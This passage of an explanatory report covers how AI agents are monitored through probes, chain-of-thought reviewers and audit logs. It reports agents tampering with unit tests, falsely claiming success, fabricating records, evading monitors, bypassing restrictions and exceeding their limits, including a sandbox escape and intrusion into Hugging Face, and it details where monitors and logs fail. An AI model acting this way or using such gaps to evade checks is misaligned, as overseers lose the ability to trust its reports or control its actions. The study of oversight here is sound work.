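Training starts with both weights and the constant at 0, so every example scores 0.5. The error on each example is its label minus its score, which is +0.5 for the deceptive ones and -0.5 for the honest ones. The simplest kind of training step multiplies each activity by its error and adds up the results:

w1 = 0.5×2 + 0.5×3 - 0.5×0 - 0.5×1 = 2

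w2 = 0.5×1 + 0.5×0 - 0.5×1 - 0.5×2 = -1

b = 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0

The last example still scores 0.5, so training would continue, but this crude probe can already score a new case. If agent-07's activity at 02:17:08 is (1.8, 1.0), the total is 2×1.8 - 1×1.0 = 2.6, and sigmoid(2.6) is 0.93. The score means that the activity is more like the examples somebody labelled deceptive than those labelled honest.

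Probes need little computation because they reuse numbers that the model already produces, whereas a second language model has to read the whole transcript. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected high-stakes interactions and deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that read text. But probes require labelled data. Tillman and Mossing found that asking a model about a passage was a reasonable method when computing power was plentiful, but that probes could do substantially better with enough labelled examples. When both computing power and labelled examples were available, they recommended asking the model the question and then probing its activity instead of using its answer. They tested these methods on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and film reviews, which people can label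 fairly easily. A probe can learn only what its labels mark, and an agent's purpose is much harder to label.

On deception itself the headline results are excellent. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters, in which probes reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The title hints at a limit. These probes seem to detect an internal conflict, which a model with no qualms might not have.)

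A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most of what it is meant to detect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on agent runs. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. More than a third of the falsifying runs therefore scored between the two thresholds. Even a 2% rate can produce many false alarms, because a long run has many turns and each could trigger one.

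The runs in that test came from Google's Gemini, but the probe used the internal activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts. The probe therefore didn't measure Gemini's internal activity. Analyzing transcripts this way takes little compute and is useful for a customer whose provider doesn't share internal activity. But it is weaker evidence about the agent's own state than the word "probe" suggests.

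### What a monitor caught when it could read the reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) provides the best direct comparison of the two kinds of monitor. The agent was a reasoning model partway through training, in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Its task each time was to make all the unit tests pass in a partly written code repository. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. The agent alternated between writing reasoning and viewing or editing files.

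The designers wanted working code, but an agent could also make the tests pass by tampering with them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In some runs the agent wrote "Let's hack". In another, it reasoned that it could define a function that always skipped the tests, and then added that function to the test settings.

OpenAI used an ordinary language model, GPT-4o, as the monitor and adapted it only with a prompt. One version saw only actions, such as commands and code changes. A second version also saw the chain of thought. The researchers then sorted the hacks by which version caught them. The second version caught nearly everything the first did, since the share that only the first caught was barely visible on OpenAI's chart. The second version also caught many hacks that the first missed, and OpenAI calls it "far more effective".

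The monitoring was useful during training. The agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment, and each time staff noticed and fixed the fault that allowed it.

A monitor predictably does better with more to read. The more interesting result is that GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, could supervise a reasoning model this way. This matters because no monitor could supervise the strongest agent if monitors always had to be stronger than the agents they supervise.

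Still, the comparison leaves out any hacks that both versions missed. The agent also had no particular reason to hide its thinking. When OpenAI penalised other agents during training for writing such thoughts, they cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI expects the advantage of reading the reasoning to grow as agents do more complex work, because a planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of code. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

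### Measuring how much the reasoning gives away

Reward hacking in coding tasks is a narrow basis for a general claim. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented 13 evaluations in 24 environments to measure monitorability, which means how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from what it is allowed to read. The evaluations have three designs:

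- *Intervention.* The researchers change one thing in the agent's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the behaviour.
- *Process.* The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that needs certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property.* The researchers can measure some property of the result independently, such as whether the code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

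The usual score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property it is looking for, and specificity is how often it passes cases that don't. A monitor that flags 90 of 100 bad runs and passes 80 of 100 good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores about 0.25.

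Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that intervention evaluations need more care. They run each problem 30 times with the change, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If the model gives the hinted answer in 24 runs with the hint and 6 without, the rates are 0.8 and 0.2, and the effect of the hint is 0.6. Only about 0.6 / 0.8, or three quarters, of the 24 hinted answers are due to the hint, so even a perfect monitor shouldn't find the hint's influence in all of them.

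If the effect is close to zero, chance largely determines the score. OpenAI's original method kept every problem with an estimated effect above zero, and showed monitorability falling late in one training run. Guan and colleagues found that this drop was mostly noise, because the method required the monitor to find sandbagging in runs where the model had probably just got the answer wrong. Their revised method uses some of the runs to decide whether there is an effect and the others to calculate the score. A small rise or fall in these scores may therefore not reflect a change in the model.

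OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the agent's reasoning. One exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where monitorability was very low.

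OpenAI also tried asking the agent about its conduct afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved detection, mainly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply and not just the reply itself. PocketOS's staff, who questioned their agent after it deleted the database, might have learned more from its reasoning than from its confession.

Researchers outside OpenAI have begun to use these tests. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of the evaluations on 12 models to see whether a model that can follow instructions about its own chain of thought is also harder to monitor. The answer depended on the instruction and the evaluation, which is a reason to distrust any single number for a model's monitorability.

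The newest results are worse for this kind of oversight. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, and the model can do much more without writing any reasoning. In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could lead it to write disproportionately less. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that even monitors with access to everything, not just the reasoning, did significantly worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most output lengths.

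This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down has less need for a chain of thought. In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from two training runs that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then. But Astra's control over its own chain of thought increased during that stage. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and so thinks Astra could evade monitors mainly on tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning.

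Even so, OpenAI's evaluations indicate that in many categories of severe misbehaviour, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to detect without access to the system's reasoning. Losing that access matters most in subtle cases, such as the failed database repairs.

### Monitoring agents at work

Evaluations show what monitors can detect in staged situations. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it also monitors the coding agents its own employees use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, reviewed 99.9% of this internal traffic, and most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups. The model read everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and the chain of thought. The system passed more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

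The monitor flagged agents that had encoded commands to evade other monitors, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. It found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. OpenAI thought the agents were too eager to get around obstacles in pursuit of the user's goal, and saw no sign of motives beyond the task.

The actions on that list are solid findings, but the absences are less certain, because they depend on how well the monitor recognises things it has never seen in practice. The monitor did flag everything that employees had reported on their own, but this is a fairly weak test, since employees report only what they happen to notice. A monitor from the same family as the agent might also share its faults or be biased in its favour. OpenAI's staff said they ran several monitors over each session, including older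 models, partly for this reason.

One flagged case shows that even a full transcript can leave an agent's purpose unclear. An agent was asked hundreds of times what time it was, and eventually its replies included orders to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI's staff thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at an attack. Some outside readers of the same transcript thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

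Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used its monitor to forecast how the model would behave. It had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last turn of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, while another model simulated the tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns at severity 3 or above (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged turns, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without permission. Neither model triggered severity 4, which requires a broader plan. The monitor has only ever assigned that level in false alarms or artificial tests.

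OpenAI judged misalignment in these runs from the chain of thought. Astra's chain of thought reveals less, so part of the fall in flags could be due to the monitor having less evidence. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because tests that grade actions directly also show less misalignment. In one test, a second model had just refused to let the agent run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

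### What the inference adds to a log

Early warning is the clearest gain. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior. Pausing also works only if the monitor acts before the harm is done. A human review within 30 minutes would not have saved backups that the agent deleted in a second, but it might have prevented any further deletions the agent intended.

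A monitor that reads reasoning can also detect ideas that never become events. OpenAI sampled GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on very hard hacking exercises and found that 43% contained speculation about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2% of cases. A network log would show only the contacts, but a developer who reads the speculation can close a channel between agents before any agent finds it.

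Failed attempts leave events, but these can look trivial. In one incident that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the long-running model found that its searches had frozen and issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. A log would hold an odd command and an error, and an investigator who skims for damage would find none. The investigator has to ask what the model was trying to do, and what would have happened if the command had run, to learn that the model will risk everything on a machine to clear a minor blockage.

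Telling error from deception is harder, and the system's reasoning may settle only part of the question. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise. Judging from its actions alone, it might have overlooked the limits of its task. But in a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, Astra discussed those limits in its chain of thought every time and still often went beyond them, so it probably hadn't overlooked them. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, which it was, and the institute is running further experiments to find out whether that belief affected its actions.

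## The case for checking inferences against records

Suppose a monitor reads agent-07's transcript and concludes that the agent deleted the backups to hide damage it had done to the database. People who favour combining the two methods would treat this conclusion as a hypothesis and check it against the database's own log, because rereading the sentence that raised the suspicion can't show whether the conclusion is wrong. If the monitor is right, the log should contain the damaging command, timestamped before the deletion. If the log is complete and contains no such command, the monitor was probably wrong.

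### Ninety-five files in an hour

Computer security had a version of this idea decades before language models. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), the consultant James Anderson proposed that programs should search audit records for signs of misuse. His concerns included employees who abuse their legitimate access and intruders who use an employee's password. Access controls let both in, but their patterns of use may look odd.

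Dorothy Denning turned this into a general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who exploits a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. A program builds a profile of each user's normal activity from the audit records, and then compares new records with the profile. One of her tests needs only the mean m of some count and its standard deviation s, which measures how far the count usually strays from the mean. The program raises an alarm about a new value x if

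|x - m| > d × s

where d is a number that the security staff choose. Suppose agent-07 reads 40 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company sets d to 4. The alarm then goes off above 40 + 4 × 10 = 80 files. (The lower limit is 0, so reading too few files never raises it.) One night the agent reads 95 files in an hour, which is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the alarm goes off.

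Denning justified the test with Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most 1/d² of values can lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. For d = 4, this is one in 16. With a check every hour, an agent doing nothing unusual could cause up to 1.5 false alarms a day. If the counts followed a bell curve, it would cause fewer than one a year. Agents tend to work in bursts, so the real figure is probably between the two.

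The alarm shows only that reading 95 files is unusual for agent-07. Ruiz may have given the agent a bigger task that night, a fault may have made it read the same files repeatedly, or it may have followed a planted instruction to collect customer data. The investigator can use other entries in the log to help choose between these explanations. A bigger task should have its own entry shortly before the burst of reads. A fault should show up as many reads of a few files, and data theft as reads of files unrelated to the task, perhaps followed by a connection to an outside machine.

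Denning acknowledged that a person might escape detection by changing their behaviour gradually. An agent that reads 75 files every hour stays under the hourly limit of 80, though it reads 1,800 files a day instead of the usual 960. If the program keeps updating its averages, it will eventually treat the higher rate as normal.

### Judging the whole run

A count of file reads also leaves out their order, and a rule that allows or forbids one action at a time doesn't account for order either. This became a practical problem for OpenAI with a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI disclosed the model's failures in July 2026. The company's controls, like those of many AI assistants, mostly dealt with single actions, blocking some and asking the user to approve others.

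Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. The old controls had apparently benefited from the fact that models gave up, which nobody had needed to write down as a safeguard. A model that keeps trying can learn what an approval system fails to detect, as this one did when it disguised a login credential. OpenAI concluded that overseers should also ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

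The formula for comparing explanations helps to show why the sequence carries more information. Suppose an agent takes four steps, and each is three times as likely if the agent is getting around a restriction as it would be in honest work. A monitor that judges each step separately sees a factor of 3 every time, which is too weak for an alarm. A monitor that reads all four can multiply the factors:

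3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

If the odds of evasion started at 1 to 1,000, they are now 81 to 1,000, a probability of about 7.5%. The agent is still probably innocent, but the run is worth a closer look.

The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent once we assume one explanation or the other. If the agent misread an instruction at the start and the other steps followed naturally from the misreading, the last three steps add very little, and the right factor may be closer to 3 than to 81. A language-model monitor can make the same mistake without doing the calculation explicitly, by treating four consequences of one misunderstanding as four signs of bad intent. Some of what looks like defiance late in a run may also be forgetfulness. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An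 investigator should therefore check how long ago the agent last read the rule it broke.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built the monitor that can interrupt a run, and gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions. In replays of earlier failures, the safeguards missed some low-severity cases. In one of them, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, then logged in to the same user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. A list of logins would not show that the model had no good reason for the logins.

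A false alarm can interrupt a long run and stop useful work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, though that is a short time to observe rare failures.

The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for the pause and for describing the failures in detail, but objected that catching such behaviour doesn't fix the underlying misalignment. A model that gets around restrictions whenever it can will still tend to do so after a monitor has stopped it. This is a fair criticism of relying on monitors alone, but it applies less to checking inferences, because a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether it defied an instruction or forgot it.

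### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI extended its monitoring considerably after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four layers of monitoring, numbered 0 to 3: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The early layers use little computing power and cover a lot of activity, while the later ones use more on fewer cases.

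The probes score the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text that a model produces at each step. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI tunes them to catch as many possible problems as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a report in Spanish, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

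The random sample is a clever part of the design because without it OpenAI couldn't use this traffic to estimate how many problems the probes miss. To take some invented numbers, suppose the system handles 100,000 stretches of activity and the probes flag 3,000. The reviewer reads those and a random 5% of the other 97,000, or about 8% of the total. If it finds two real problems in the random sample, the probes have probably missed around 40 altogether. That estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and it leaves out any problem that the reviewer can't recognise either.

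The reviewer is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more text. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for this work. The system that OpenAI described in March 2026 reviewed sessions after they had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*), which is rather late for an agent that works for days.

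If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over. It can read the monitored agent's earlier transcripts, including those from before a summary, and put the events in order. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation, which matters because a hacking exercise may require the agent to attack a server. It can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence more closely. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security, where someone may have to step in, and for alignment, where the behaviour may deserve study even if it poses no immediate danger.

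For sensitive work, the automated investigation then compares the conversation with network logs, system telemetry (the measurements that machines report about their own operation) and information from past incidents. This comparison checks inferences about the agent against records that the agent didn't write. The security investigator uses it to decide whether to alert a person.

Not all work goes through every layer:

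| Work inside OpenAI | Do the probes screen it first? | Does the system compare flagged cases with outside records? | When can an alert page staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced reinforcement learning runs | No, it goes straight to the reviewer | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | No, it goes straight to the reviewer | Yes | Never, as paging is off |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | In working hours |
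| Less sensitive work | Yes | No, the investigative agent can alert staff directly | In working hours |

NDTV Profit attributes the decision to skip the probes to their "sensitivity", which could mean that they miss too much or flag too much. Diario TI reports that OpenAI limits paging because there are too many false alarms to keep it on around the clock for everything. Internal Codex traffic is therefore investigated thoroughly, but without round-the-clock paging.

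Coverage also depends on the model. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every other setting in which the model has tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex.

This monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it. OpenAI added that the overhead varies substantially by type of work. The estimate is also older than the October description, so the current figure may differ.

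A developer could save money by using a weaker reviewer, but it would probably catch fewer cases. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol found significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than monitors based on Terra and Luna, two other models of that generation. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. OpenAI's post gives no detection rates.

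Unlike Denning's method, which derives suspicions from records, OpenAI's consults the records only after a suspicion arises. This takes less work, since nobody has to match every conversation with every network connection, but an innocent-looking conversation may never be compared with the records. If agent-07's transcript described routine maintenance while the network log showed a large upload to an unknown machine, the probes and the reviewer might both pass the transcript, and nothing in this system would then trigger a check of the network log. Somebody therefore needs to watch the network separately. OpenAI said in August that it was also improving its collection and monitoring of security logs.

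### When reasoning and records agree, and when they don't

Agent-07 wrote that the nightly folder looked like old copies, and the storage system's log shows that the files disappeared four seconds later. The two sources agree, so the investigator can be fairly sure that the agent did what it proposed. But this agreement is little evidence that the agent *believed* the files were old, because an agent that wanted a cover story would have written the same sentence and deleted the same files.

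To test the belief, the investigator needs a record that could have contradicted it. Suppose the database log shows that agent-07 restored a table from the newest backup an hour earlier. The agent had then just treated the folder as a set of working backups, so the stated belief becomes hard to accept. If the logs are complete and show only that the agent listed the folder, the belief is better supported, because the logs could have contradicted it.

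In ordinary work, agents sometimes say one thing and do another. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% of the sessions (roughly 170) contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and around 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. An overseer can check such a claim against the reviewing agent's records.

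In one of Zhang's examples, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent failed to convert one of them and deleted it, then announced "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. The change to the file shows that the announcement was wrong, but the agent might simply have lost track. However, in its reasoning just before the announcement, the agent had noted that it removed a failing test, which it then left out of its report. That makes an honest error less likely, although a sloppy summary is still possible. The written reasoning was more accurate here than the report to the user, so an investigator who distrusted everything the agent wrote would have dismissed the best evidence.

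An investigator who finds a contradiction should also consider that the record may be wrong. If agent-07 wrote that it had checked the folder's dates but the log shows no such check, the agent may have invented the check, or it may have read the dates through a tool call that the log missed. Which is more likely depends on how often the log misses calls to that tool, and the company can measure this by making test calls and counting how many the log records.

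An action or plan that appears in only the log or only the reasoning is harder to interpret. If an action is in the log but not in the reasoning, it may have been too routine to mention, the agent may have left it out deliberately, or another program may have used the agent's account. Knowing whether the agent usually mentions such actions helps. A plan that is in the reasoning but not in the log is just as ambiguous, since the agent may have dropped it or carried it out on a machine that keeps no log.

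Sometimes the written record makes an alarming event look much less sinister. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after the user told it not to send messages on Slack. OpenAI found that the agent had taken this instruction to cover the monitoring notifications as well. An investigator who saw only the disabled alerts might well suspect sabotage. Part of OpenAI's explanation is easy to check, because the user's instruction should appear in the transcript before the change to the alerts. The agent's motive is still an inference, but it is supported by evidence that didn't come from the agent.

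The misreading was innocent, and the alerts were still off.

### When both sources fail together

Comparing two sources helps only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of serious incidents and the log misses 5%. If the failures are independent, both miss an incident only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. Now suppose that in another 2% of incidents a single fault disables both, for instance because the server that collects the transcripts and the logs has stopped working. The share that both miss becomes

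0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249

or about 2.5%, five times as much. Almost all of it comes from the shared fault, so a better monitor would hardly help.

The program that runs an agent typically writes both the transcript and the log of tool calls. Comparing the two can show that the agent misdescribed its actions, but not that the program left something out of both. An outside log can have the same problem if it passes through the same collector or if the agent's account can edit it.

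In 1980, Anderson described the worst case, a "clandestine" user who has gained enough control over a computer to work below the level at which it writes audit records. AI agents can gain that kind of control too. Diario TI reports that during the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An agent with such access might be able to change the evidence investigators would use to check its reasoning.

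Agents may also create false evidence for reasons other than fooling a monitor. OpenAI uses auditor agents, which vary a model's tasks and surroundings to provoke misbehaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These auditors have found models that fabricated replacements for lost records without telling the user. If agent-07 did this with a damaged log, an investigator could later compare the agent's account with the fabricated log and find that they match perfectly. Because these cases were deliberately provoked, they are weak evidence of how often models fabricate records in ordinary use.

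Gaps can also leave nothing to compare, even if they don't make either source less accurate. The July incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later tested the version of the system used before the expansion and found ways for activity to escape review.

Supporters of combining the methods can reply that these are reasons to choose the second source carefully. The storage provider's record of the deletion is a better check on agent-07 than the company's own log of tool calls, because a fault in the company's software can't remove it and agent-07 has no account with the provider. A network log from equipment that the agent can't administer is also a better check. Even then, if nobody at the company thinks of the log-in system as something an agent might attack, the company may neither record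 changes to it nor tell the monitor to look for them.

Deliberate tests can find some of these gaps. When an auditor agent provokes a model into crossing a boundary, the testers know from the set-up what the model did, so they can check whether the monitor, the network log, both or neither caught it. The cases that neither caught are the most useful, since the testers would have missed them in ordinary monitoring.

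## Which method warns in time, tested on the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But roughly 1,200 of them wrote to one another on an improvised message board, according to METR (2026), a research group that investigated the incident with Redwood Research. The board was on an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages, and some agents also used that server to reach the internet. Several guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems, ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

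The incident allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods. OpenAI had security tools on its network, the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the times of the main events to the minute, in UTC. It dates the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 on 11 July, so a warning had to come before then to be useful to Hugging Face.

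### Three alerts and how staff read them

A warning can fail because nobody recorded the event, because the record set off no alert, or because the people who received the alert misjudged it. Better logging fixes only the first problem, and most of OpenAI's trouble seems to have come after the events were recorded.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which ones respond. Incident responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

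The sweep was weak evidence, because agents in a hacking test may well scan for open ports even if they stay within its limits. The message board was much stronger evidence, because agents that were supposed to be isolated should not have been leaving notes for one another. The responders had found the board. OpenAI had recorded the events, alerted people to them and traced them to the right test, but it misjudged how much they mattered.

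The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator rights over the package server and created two administrator accounts there the previous evening. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed until July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using the board about a month before the sweep, along with cases of forbidden internet access. Few others seem to have learned of this. When the package server failed late on 4 July, the leaders of the response did not know about the board, or at least did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

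The alert of 5 July followed that failure. OpenAI learned of the problem partly because the agents had clumsily overloaded the server with traffic. This time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different weakness.

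OpenAI had treated the matter as a server vulnerability and fixed it, but the model and the test were the same as before. Anyone who had asked what the agents were trying to achieve would have expected them to look for another way out. The events of the previous week would have supported that inference about purpose, even without access to the agents' reasoning. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the run each time the agents gained a new capability.

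OpenAI's timeline shows no further alert for two weeks after 5 July. In that time the agents rebuilt their message board, broke into a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud computing company, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could later give times for all of these events, so some record of them existed, even if incomplete, but alerting failed. The security tools raised no alarm, and OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. It had concentrated them on its employees' use of frontier models and on reinforcement learning, which it considered the highest-risk work.

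The third alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, over eight days after the first leak. It flagged unusual calls to identity systems, which control who can access what. Staff linked the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

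Those calls were part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected them with Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies could connect the cases by matching records, without having to infer what the agents wanted.

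### What the victim could see

Hugging Face had no access to the agents' reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company caught the intrusion from security telemetry. A language model separated real signals from daily noise, and the correlation between several of them revealed the compromise. Judging which events belonged to an attack is also a form of interpretation, but the model worked from events alone.

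Detection was not especially quick. The first secrets leaked early on a Saturday, about 58 hours before the last recorded action. That action came at 14:14 on the Monday, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

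Hugging Face's later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 9 to 13 July. Its investigators took these mainly from the agents' logs on an outside code sandbox, which the agents had used as a base, and then matched them against Hugging Face's own platform logs. The platform logs alone might therefore have given a much less detailed account. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the investigators' description of the method.

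The total averages roughly 160 actions an hour over four and a half days. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's findings, reports that most of them failed. A person reading such a log in order would spend most of their time on failed actions. But a burst of failures can be a useful alarm, and Denning's 1987 method could have handled that kind of count.

Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to read the log, which they say took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on their own machines. The blocked requests complicate the hope that AI will help investigators keep up with AI attackers, which Hugging Face says increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

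The victim of an attack will seldom have access to the attacker's reasoning during the attack. Inferring intent from that reasoning can give the AI's developer early warning, but an outside company has to rely on recorded events or on a warning from the developer.

### Replaying July with the new monitors

OpenAI later ran the recorded behaviour through its four-layer monitoring system. NDTV Profit reports that the system would have raised an alert roughly 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

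The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". A monitor would need little judgement to flag that. Someone who saw only the commands would first have had to find out whose server it was and whether the test allowed the agent to attack it.

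Still, a replay is weaker evidence than a live detection. The developer knows what the monitor has to find and can keep adjusting it until it succeeds. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a monitor, each with a 30% chance of catching any given incident in time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version catches the known incident is

1 - 0.7^10 = 0.97

The developer then keeps a version that passed, which still has a 30% chance of catching the *next* incident. OpenAI may not have done anything this crude, but it did use what it learned from its investigation to improve its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour that occurred in this incident. It made that improvement for its retrospective reviews, and the replayed system may well have included it.

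Replaying one incident also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every agent in every hacking test would have passed the replay, but its false alarms would soon have made it useless. The hard part in ExploitGym is distinguishing hacking that is part of the test from hacking that isn't. Measuring how well a monitor does this takes many ordinary runs as well as disastrous ones.

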